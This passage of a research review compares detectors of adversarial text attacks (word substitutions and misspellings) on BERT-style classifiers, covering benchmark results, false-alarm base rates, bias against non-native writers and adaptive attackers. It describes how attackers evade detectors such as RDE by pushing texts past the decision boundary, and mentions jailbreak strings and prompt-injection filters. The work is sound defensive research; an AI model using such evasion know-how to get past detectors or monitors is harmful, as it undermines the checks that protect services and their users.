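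But a confidence of 90% may not be very far from the boundary. Yin and colleagues chose the threshold so that attacked and clean texts had about the same average confidence, yet the confidence rule still had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 on the far TextFooler examples. Presumably most clean texts score close to 100% and a few uncertain ones lower the average, while the attacked texts lie in between. An attacker who aimed for 99% confidence might remove more of the signal that ADDMU uses.

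This question remains open for more recent detectors. The 2026 GPS paper and Zhu and colleagues' comparison test only attacks in their ordinary form. Random masking succeeded on far-boundary texts, so there is reason to expect that GPS would keep some of its accuracy, but RDE's losses show why that needs testing.

### What each detector requires

The number of runs counts how often the classifier has to process a text or an altered copy of it.

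| Detector | Access to the classifier | Use of attacked texts | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | features | none | 1 |
| WDR | logits | training (1,500) | one per word, plus 1 |
| GradMLMD | gradients | setting the threshold | k per hidden word, plus 1 |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | logits | choosing settings | 26 |
| GPS | features and gradients | training (2,500 per setting) | 21, plus a gradient calculation |
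| ADDMU | dropout | choosing settings (100) | at least 110 |

Zhu and colleagues consider access to a classifier's internals unrealistic because commercial models are usually proprietary. This is an obstacle for a company that rents a classifier over the internet, but a company that trained its own can read the features and gradients. Renters can still use WDR or Randomized Substitution and Vote if the service returns scores as well as labels.

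WDR and GPS need attacked texts for training, but these don't have to come from the attack that the detector will face. WDR detected TextFooler attacks after training on PWWS. GPS had an F1 score of 0.839 on BERT-Attack after training on TextFooler, and 0.844 after training on BERT-Attack itself.

The number of classifier runs is harder to reduce. WDR would need about 160 for a typical IMDB review, so a site that receives 10,000 reviews a day would need 1.6 million runs a day. GPS can skip most of its runs, because hiding five words gave over 98% of the performance of hiding fifty. RDE needs the least computation, with one run per text and about 25 seconds of fitting beforehand, but its performance also fell the most when attackers continued past the decision boundary.

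## Are substitutions harder for the same detector?

Word substitutions are harder to detect than misspellings for some detectors and easier for others. Most papers can't show which is harder because they cover only one kind of attack. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested RTD-Guard only on word substitutions. But three papers report tests of the same detectors on both kinds, with the same classifiers and datasets.

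### Two detectors, opposite orders

The results in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* support the claim that substitutions are harder to detect. GPS hides important words one at a time and measures how far the text's features move. The paper trains a separate detector for each attack and compares GPS with a sharpness-based detector, which looks for the small input change that most raises the classifier's loss and flags the text if the rise is large. The table gives the accuracy of both. DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

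| Dataset and classifier | GPS: DeepWordBug | GPS: TextFooler | GPS: BERT-Attack | Sharpness: DeepWordBug | Sharpness: TextFooler | Sharpness: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, RoBERTa | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| News, DeBERTa | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.786 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.958 | 0.919 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | 0.968 | 0.859 | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
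| Yelp, RoBERTa | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Yelp, DeBERTa | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.911 | 0.905 |

GPS did best on DeepWordBug's misspellings and worst on BERT-Attack's substitutions in every row. But on average, its scores on the two substitution attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, differed by 6 points, while its scores on TextFooler and DeepWordBug differed by less than 4. The choice of substitution attack therefore matters at least as much as whether the attack misspells words.

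The sharpness-based detector did worse on misspellings than on TextFooler in all six rows, but only by 1 to 3 points. With 1,000 test texts per experiment, any one of these differences could be due to chance, though six in the same direction are less likely to be. The paper also pools film and restaurant reviews and reports F1 scores, which are slightly higher on misspellings (0.835) than on TextFooler (0.829). The two seem about equally hard for this detector.

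The paper also tests TextShield, which feeds several gradient-based measures of word importance to four small neural networks. TextShield was more accurate on misspellings than on BERT-Attack in all six cases, but more accurate on misspellings than on TextFooler in only two.

### Detectors that do worse on misspellings

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* compares WDR, GradMask and MLMD, three detectors that hide words and check the classifier's output. It tests each one on three datasets and four classifiers, for 36 comparisons in total. Detection accuracy was lower on DeepWordBug than on TextFooler in 35 of them, and the average gap across all 36 was 4 points. Accuracy on DeepWordBug was also lower than on PWWS in 31 of the 36.

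TextBugger, which mixes letter edits with word replacements, ranked between DeepWordBug and TextFooler in detection difficulty in 25 of the 36 cases. This is roughly what we would expect if the letter edits themselves made detection harder for these methods.

Yoo and colleagues found a larger difference. In an appendix, they tested their density estimator, RDE, on 3,000 texts altered by Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack, to show that it also works on misspellings. It does, but its scores are lower than for any of the substitution attacks they tested. The table gives AUCs with BERT as the classifier.

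| Detector | IMDB: misspellings | IMDB: four substitution attacks | News: misspellings | News: four substitution attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.550 | 0.673 to 0.769 | 0.713 | 0.730 to 0.910 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.902 | 0.924 to 0.953 | 0.899 | 0.920 to 0.935 |
| RDE | 0.910 | 0.952 to 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.954 to 0.975 |

The same holds for RoBERTa. Perplexity does barely better than guessing on misspelled film reviews (0.550), which is surprising because it measures how improbable a text is.

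### Training on one kind and testing on the other

A service that trains a detector can't know which attack it will face. The GPS paper therefore trained GPS on one attack and tested it on another, using film and restaurant reviews. These are the F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
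| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

GPS detected BERT-Attack poorly when trained on misspellings, but detected misspellings fairly well when trained on BERT-Attack. On TextFooler, which also substitutes words, the two versions performed exactly the same. So training on misspellings transfers poorly to BERT-Attack, but not to word substitution in general.

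The paper explains the failure by saying that DeepWordBug is the weakest attack and that training on a weak attack can't prepare a detector for a strong one. But it calls DeepWordBug weak because detectors catch it easily, so the explanation mostly restates the result.

The threshold may be part of the problem. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, a detector that caught half the attacks and flagged 4% of the clean texts would have an F1 score of 0.649. If that is what happened, a lower threshold might recover many of the missed attacks. An AUC would show whether it could, but the paper reports only F1 scores for these transfers.

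The sharpness-based detector lost nothing in the same transfer, scoring 0.839 on BERT-Attack whether its developers had set it up on misspellings or on BERT-Attack itself. It compares a single number with a threshold, so it has little to learn from a particular attack. When GPS was trained on a single attack, TextFooler gave the best average score over the three attacks, 0.886, compared with 0.860 for BERT-Attack and 0.822 for DeepWordBug.

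### Why the kind of attack may matter less than it seems

In *TextDefense*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call word-level attacks the most difficult to defend against. But their account of how attacks work suggests that a detector that monitors the classifier should react similarly to misspellings and word substitutions. A misspelling replaces an important word with a string the classifier doesn't recognize, and a rare synonym replaces it with a word the classifier has hardly learned. In both cases, the classifier loses the word it relied on, and irrelevant words gain influence.

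If so, the differences in the tables may come largely from other features of the attacks.

Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack may have changed far fewer words than TextFooler. It made only one or two edits in their own experiments, and *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacked texts, lists it among the attacks that limit the number of changed words. Yoo and colleagues don't state the limit they used. If it was one or two words, that would explain perplexity's poor score, because one very improbable word raises the perplexity of a 161-word review by only a few percent. The comparison would then be between one or two typos and the roughly thirteen synonyms that TextFooler substitutes in a long review.

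DeepWordBug can make up to 30 edits, so in a long review it may change more words than TextFooler does, which would make its misspellings easier to detect. The number of words changed may differ as much between the two misspelling attacks as between either of them and a substitution attack.

**How the classifier splits words.** A word-based network treats "flim" as an unknown word, but BERT may read it as two or more fragments. In the masking results, the average gap between TextFooler and DeepWordBug was 5 points for BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT, but 3 points for the two word-based networks. One might expect the opposite, because hiding a word that a word-based network already treats as unknown should change little, which would make misspellings especially hard to detect in those networks.

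Fragments may also help GPS detect misspellings. It calculates a word's importance by adding up the gradients of its fragments, so a misspelling that splits into four fragments can receive a high score just from having more gradients to add than a common synonym that stays whole.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model* attributes the good results on TextFooler to the attack's careful choice of similar words, which leaves the altered text close to the decision boundary. A letter edit may push the text further past that boundary. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, a classifier labels "the acting is amateurish" negative with 63.7% confidence. Changing the last word to "aateurish" makes the label positive with 91.2% confidence, and "amateirish" makes it positive with 82.1%. Substituting "enthusiastic" makes it positive with only 62.3%.

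RDE caught far fewer attacks when TextFooler continued past the boundary. If misspellings usually go further past it too, that could explain RDE's lower scores on them, but one sentence isn't enough evidence that they do.

A word substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning, which a misspelling rarely does. If a substitution turns criticism into "The acting is enthusiastic," a classifier that labels the sentence positive is correct, so there is no mistake to detect. Readers often gave BERT-Attack's short texts a different label from the original, so some of GPS's difficulty with BERT-Attack may come from substitutions that changed the correct label.

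GPS's test sets contain only successful attacks, so the detector is tested on a different selection of texts for each attack. Success rates vary widely. In *TCAB*, which limited every attack to 500 queries per text, DeepWordBug succeeded on 74% of film reviews, TextFooler on 51% and Pruthi and colleagues' attack on 19%. On single sentences, TextFooler had the highest success rate, at 94%, compared with 79% for DeepWordBug.

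Including failed attacks would create a different problem. When Yoo and colleagues included them, RDE's AUC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, which often fail, but hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS. They note that a failed attack can be nearly identical to a clean text. An attack that often fails would look hard to detect even if its successful attempts were easy to detect.

DeepWordBug and TextFooler both failed on most texts of more than 1,000 words in *TCAB*. If the clean texts include very long ones and the attacked texts don't, a detector can gain accuracy from length alone. But length doesn't explain the masking results, because the average gap between TextFooler and DeepWordBug was about 4 points on single sentences, news items and film reviews alike.

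Length doesn't explain why GPS did so well on misspelled IMDB reviews either. Yelp reviews are nearly as long, but GPS was only 2 points more accurate on misspellings than on TextFooler substitutions there, compared with 7 points on IMDB. Even when GPS hid random words, its accuracy with the two classifiers was 0.936 and 0.929 on misspelled IMDB reviews, but 0.846 and 0.731 on TextFooler. On the other datasets, random hiding gave nearly equal results for the two attacks. The misspelled IMDB reviews may contain unusually many edits, or they may differ from the clean ones in a way unrelated to the attack, such as formatting. Without IMDB, the gap in GPS's accuracy between misspellings and TextFooler shrinks to less than 2 points.

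IMDB probably also affects another of the paper's conclusions, that misspellings work through a different mechanism. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* infers this from finding no correlation, for misspellings, between ranking the altered words well and detecting the attack (−0.10), but that figure combines all three datasets. On news items and restaurant reviews, choosing words by gradient instead of at random raised accuracy on misspellings from about 0.78 to between 0.90 and 0.93, so finding the altered words seems to have helped there.

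### The claim for each kind of detector

Word substitutions are harder to detect than misspellings for some detectors but not for others. The table includes results from earlier sections where researchers used the same method on both kinds of attack.

| Detector | Harder to detect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | substitutions | Zhou and colleagues' corrector flagged most misspelled words but few substituted ones |
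| Reader who knows the text was attacked | substitutions | in *Breaking the Reviewer*, students found the altered paragraph far more often when it contained misspellings |
| Rare-word detector | usually misspellings | Chen and colleagues' test caught most tweets altered by TextFooler or PWWS, but few of DeepWordBug's |
| Perplexity and RDE | misspellings | consistent, but from one misspelling attack that may have changed very few words |
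| WDR, GradMask and MLMD | misspellings, slightly | 35 of 36 comparisons with TextFooler |
| GPS | substitutions, especially BERT-Attack | all six comparisons, with a small gap between TextFooler and misspellings outside IMDB |
| Sharpness and TextShield | no clear difference between TextFooler and misspellings | small gaps, or gaps in both directions |

The claim that word substitutions are harder to detect than misspellings is best supported for spell-checkers and attentive readers, because both can recognise a misspelling without any information about the classifier. It doesn't hold in general for detectors that monitor the classifier's behaviour.

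### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fair test would alter the same words in the same texts in both ways. If the attacker changes "film" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", one version would say "movie" and the other "flim". The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose texts that the classifier labels correctly, and sort them by length and by its original confidence.
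2. In each text, select one, three or six words. For each word, prepare equally many synonyms that fit the context and misspellings that aren't real words.
3. Search both sets of candidates with the same method and the same number of queries. Keep the pairs in which both versions fool the classifier with about the same confidence, once near 55% and once near 95%.
4. Have people label every altered text without seeing the original, and remove pairs in which either version has lost its label.
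5. Run every detector on both versions, with the same clean texts and the same false positive rate. Train any detector that needs attacked texts on equal numbers of each kind.

To test the effect of splitting words into pieces, the researchers could compare pairs in which the synonym and the misspelling split into the same number of pieces with pairs in which they don't. They should also include pairs that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, to show whether the detector finds the edit or only signs of the classifier's mistake. A detector that finds the edit will flag "flim" even when the classifier is right, not only when the label flips.

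Pairing would also make small differences easier to measure. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, a detector catches only the misspelled version in 120 and only the substituted version in 80. The difference is 4 points, about the size of the gap in the masking experiments, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the overall catch rates were 82% and 78%, using two separate sets of 1,000 texts instead would raise the standard error to 1.8 points.

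The pairs would come only from texts on which both attacks succeed, so the researchers should report how many texts they excluded and analyse the failed attempts separately. If RDE's disadvantage on misspellings disappeared once confidence was equal, distance from the boundary would be the likely cause. If GPS still did worse on valid, well-chosen synonyms than on misspellings of the same words, that would support the original claim much better than any current comparison does.

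## What benchmark scores leave out

Most detection scores come from tests in which about half the texts are attacked, every attack has fooled the classifier, and the attacker ignores the detector. A service that runs a detector can't count on any of these conditions.

### When attacks are rare

RDE, a density estimator by Yoo and colleagues, caught 98.8% of the successful TF-adjusted attacks on BERT in a test on film reviews, at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose a service with this detector receives 10,000 reviews, 100 of them attacked. The detector catches about 99 of those but also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean reviews, so only 9% of the reviews it flags were attacked. If only ten reviews are attacked, it probably catches all ten and flags 999 clean ones, and the share falls to 1%.

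In general, if p is the share of texts that are attacked, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The table keeps T at 98.8% and varies the other two.

| False positive rate | Half attacked | 10% attacked | 1% attacked | 0.1% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 98% | 85% | 33% | 5% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
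| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of attacked texts. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023), which trains a detector together with the classifier, reports a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, if one text in a thousand is attacked, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. The lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lets more attacks through.

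Yoo and colleagues saw part of this effect when they let the attack's success rate determine the mix of attacked and clean texts. With about one attacked review for every nine clean ones, RDE's F1 score on TF-adjusted fell from 95.0 to 73.7, while its AUC fell only from 98.7 to 98.6. That F1 score means about 59% of the flagged reviews had been attacked, slightly more than the 52% in the table, so the test set probably contained slightly more attacks than one in ten. On news items, where TF-adjusted succeeds even less often, F1 fell from 95.4 to 47.4 and AUC from 97.5 to 96.6.

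A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors with these rates made mistakes independently and the service acted only when both flagged a text, it would catch 97.6% of attacks and flag 1% of clean texts. But many detectors react to the classifier's uncertainty, so they are likely to flag the same clean texts.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged text. Reviewing it takes a moderator a few minutes, but discarding it can do more damage than the attacks would. Suppose 60% of a product's honest reviews are positive, and the detector wrongly flags 8% of the positive reviews and 13% of the negative ones, or 10% overall. Discarding the flagged reviews raises the positive share by 1.3 points, to 61.3%. If one review in a thousand is attacked, the attacks can shift the share by at most 0.1 points, even if they all succeed.

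### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detectors may wrongly flag second-language writers more often, since these writers sometimes choose words that a native speaker wouldn't. The main papers on detecting word substitutions don't show whether this happens, because they report a single false positive rate for all clean texts. The closest measurements come from other fields, and their results conflict.

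In *Learning to Write Rationally*, Tang and van Hell (2024) used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each word was in 11,000 English-test essays by speakers of 11 other languages and 400 essays by native speakers. The learners' essays were less surprising than the native speakers', and the gap was more than twice as large for the least proficient group as for the most proficient. Learners probably rely more on common words and familiar phrases. Perplexity rises with average surprise, so a detector that flags high perplexity might flag learners less often than native speakers.

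An average can hide the few very odd words that a detector like RTD-Guard looks for. Tang and van Hell also measured how much the surprise varied within each essay and found no significant difference between proficiency levels. That is mildly reassuring, though one strange word in 300 would barely affect this measure.

The result may also depend on the language model. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites a study by Cong that used BERT instead and found the opposite, that writing becomes less surprising as proficiency rises. Unlike GPT-2, BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, as does the ELECTRA model in RTD-Guard.

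Yuan, Taslimipoor and colleagues (2021) give another reason to suspect that ELECTRA reacts to learners' mistakes. In *Multi-Class Grammatical Error Detection for Correction*, they used it to build a detector of grammatical errors that outperformed earlier systems. However, they trained ELECTRA further for that task, which Zhu and colleagues did not do for RTD-Guard. And RTD-Guard flags a text only if hiding the odd words changes the classifier's confidence. A wrong preposition seldom affects whether a review counts as positive, but an unusual adjective might.

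Better-known evidence of bias comes from programs that try to recognise AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven of them. On average they wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning their wording was predictable. These programs flag predictable wording as AI-written, whereas a perplexity test for word substitutions flags unpredictable wording as a possible attack, so the bias doesn't carry over and could even reverse.

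Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, show that it's risky to guess whether editing a text will raise or lower a detector's false positive rate. They ran 13 detectors of AI-written text on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector and raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for another. The same design would suit word-substitution detectors, because each pair has the same author and content and differs only in its wording. The test would also need a classifier for the manuscripts' topics, since many word-substitution detectors rely on a classifier's output.

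Unusual text doesn't always come from learners. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter meant to catch strings of near-random words that trick a chatbot into obeying harmful requests. The filter caught those strings easily but flagged about one in ten ordinary requests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, warns that code, web links and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity. On a review site, the equivalents would be product codes and the names of foreign dishes.

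### Attacks that fail

Benchmarks usually drop an altered text if the classifier still labels it correctly. This matters little for TextFooler on film reviews, where it rarely fails, but it matters a lot for subtler attacks. On news items in Yoo and colleagues' collection, BAE succeeded 14% of the time and TF-adjusted 5%, so dropping the failures would remove most of BAE's attempts and nearly all of TF-adjusted's.

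Simple arithmetic helps explain why RDE's AUC dropped so sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted when Yoo and colleagues included the failures. The AUC for a mixture is the average of the AUCs for its parts, weighted by size. Suppose RDE scores 0.975 on TF-adjusted's successful attacks on news items and can't tell the failed ones from clean text, which gives 0.5. The combined AUC is then

0.05 × 0.975 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52.

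For TextFooler on film reviews, the same assumptions give 0.97. We would therefore expect a sharp drop for the subtle attacks even if RDE still caught nearly all of their successful attempts. The failed attempts may even look less suspicious than clean text on average, because the classifier labels all of them correctly but mislabels some of the clean texts.

If strict constraints prevent an attack from changing any words, the failed attempt is identical to the original text, and there is nothing to detect.

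Under Yoo and colleagues' definition, an attempt that changes words but doesn't cause a misclassification isn't an adversarial example, and a spam filter doesn't need to flag a message it already labels correctly. Yoo and colleagues argue that failed attempts can still distort a company's totals, but a fake review written from scratch can distort them too.

An attacker's failed attempts are a more useful warning than the successful one. TextFooler needs hundreds of queries to attack a film review, and almost all of them are slightly different versions of the review that fail to fool the classifier. A service that receives them could notice the near-duplicates without judging the wording of any single one. This doesn't work if the attacker searches on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the final version.

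It makes sense to report detection rates for failed and successful attacks separately, because a single combined score would hide the difference between them. If a detector flags 98% of successful attacks, 12% of failed ones and 10% of clean texts, it protects the classifier well but does little to help identify attackers.

### Attackers who know about the detector

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues for assuming that attackers know how a detector works, because the code is often public and attackers can infer or steal what isn't. The paper also cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The defender, however, often doesn't know which attack to expect.

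An attacker who knows roughly what RDE measures can keep substituting words until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. In Yoo and colleagues' test, this lowered RDE's AUC for TextFooler by 3 points with BERT and nearly 6 with RoBERTa, with similar losses for PWWS. The attack also needed more queries, with the average for TextFooler against RoBERTa rising from 625 to 786.

The defender can also adapt, as Yoo and colleagues did by briefly retraining the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about 80 ordinary attacked texts. RDE's AUC against the adapted TextFooler recovered from 94.7 to 95.6 with BERT and from 92.9 to 94.5 with RoBERTa, and RoBERTa's accuracy on its original task didn't fall. They don't report what happens if the attacker then adapts to the retrained classifier.

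An attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector can evade RDE altogether. Yoo and colleagues approximated this case with a more extreme version of the attack. The resulting texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, and the researchers conclude that human inspectors or other kinds of detector could catch them. But they used programs for all three measurements and had no people read the texts.

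Milder adaptation seems to do little extra damage to the text. The far-boundary texts of Yin and colleagues kept their meaning almost as well as texts from ordinary attacks did. On single sentences, LanguageTool found 12.9% more errors in them than in the originals, compared with 11.7% more for the ordinary attacks. Adaptation therefore leaves visible damage mainly when the attacker takes it to an extreme.

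Misspelling attacks can adapt in the same way. Yin and colleagues let the attack of Pruthi and colleagues continue past the decision boundary. The table shows the share of the resulting misspelled texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%. The "Confidence" detector flags the texts that BERT classifies with the lowest confidence.

| Detector | SST-2: ordinary | SST-2: continued | News: ordinary | News: continued | Yelp: ordinary | Yelp: continued |
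|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 29.7% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 27.8% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Confidence | 53.2% | 31.1% | 75.7% | 49.4% | 65.4% | 51.5% |
| RDE | 41.4% | 20.0% | 77.4% | 59.5% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| ADDMU | 55.9% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |

RDE lost between a quarter and a half of its detections. Yin and colleagues found these misspellings the hardest to detect of the four attacks they tried, followed by BAE. Overall, they saw no clear difference between misspellings and word substitutions. They didn't include a spell-checker, which would have detected these misspellings much better, at least until the attacker switched to real words.

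Newer detectors, including RTD-Guard, have had less testing of this kind. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* instead argues that an adaptive attack on its detectors should be difficult or useless. The attacker would need a text that keeps its wrong label after a language model has refilled the hidden words. According to the paper, this conflicts with the attacker's goal because the language model has learned only normal text.

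The argument depends on the classifier being right about normal text, but BERT mislabels some clean reviews. An attacker could look for wording that resembles one of those reviews. Such wording may be hard to find without changing the original meaning, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

### What a detector that stops every attack would imply

Tramèr's theorem is a reason to doubt that any simple detector will withstand all attackers. A detector that withstood every attack up to some distance could be turned into a slow classifier that is robust up to half that distance.

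The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes. If any two words of the same length in a language differed in at least three letters, replacing one or two letters could never turn one word into another, so a dictionary would detect every such error. It could also correct any single replacement, because only one real word would be one letter away. English doesn't have this property, since "best" and "rest" differ in one letter.

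In Tramèr's proof, the texts that the detector accepts correspond to the real words. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Two steps of three changes each therefore lead at most six changes away from the original.

Some limits on word substitution don't obey this rule. Suppose an attacker may replace a word only with one of its synonyms. "Picture" is a synonym of "film", and "photograph" is a synonym of "picture", but "photograph" isn't a synonym of "film". The attacker can therefore change "film" to "photograph" in two steps but not in one, even though only one word of the text ends up different. A guarantee based on the number of changed words may not cover that text.

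If we count swaps instead of changed words, going from "film" to "photograph" counts as two, and the theorem then applies as long as synonymy works in both directions. It does in WordNet, but it may not in a list of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The guarantee becomes harder to believe as the number of swaps grows, because a long enough chain of synonyms can change what a review says.

Misspellings fit the theorem more easily. The number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced obeys the triangle inequality without adjustment, so a detector that handled every misspelling of up to four edits could be turned into a slow classifier that handles up to two. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think word substitutions are harder to detect. In practice, misspellings are easier to handle because a spelling corrector already does a rough version of the search in the proof. It rejects "flim"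 and looks for a nearby word it accepts, although it may choose "slim" instead of "film".

Tramèr also gives a quick way to see what a detector's published scores would imply. Start from 100% and subtract the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For RDE on film reviews attacked by TextFooler, with BERT as the classifier, this gives

100% − 10% − 3.4% − 8.1% = 78.5%.

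If RDE did this well against every attack of the same size, there would be a slow classifier that labels at least 78.5% of reviews correctly no matter how an attacker changes half as many words. Without a detector, TextFooler reduces BERT's accuracy to 0.6%. Yoo and colleagues don't claim that RDE does this well against every attack, and their own test with a fully informed attacker shows that it doesn't. Tramèr found the same weakness in the evidence for most of the image detectors with implausible scores, whose developers had tested them only on fixed attacks.

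By the theorem's converse, a certified classifier can be used to build a detector with a guarantee. Such a classifier can sometimes prove that no allowed change would alter its answer, so a service could reject every text for which the proof fails. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on one standard set of images, and the best certified detector, which handles changes twice as large, reaches 37%. The method would work for word swaps too, but it rejects every clean text that the classifier can't certify. If it rejected even one clean text in ten, the service would again face a large number of false alarms whenever attacks are rare.
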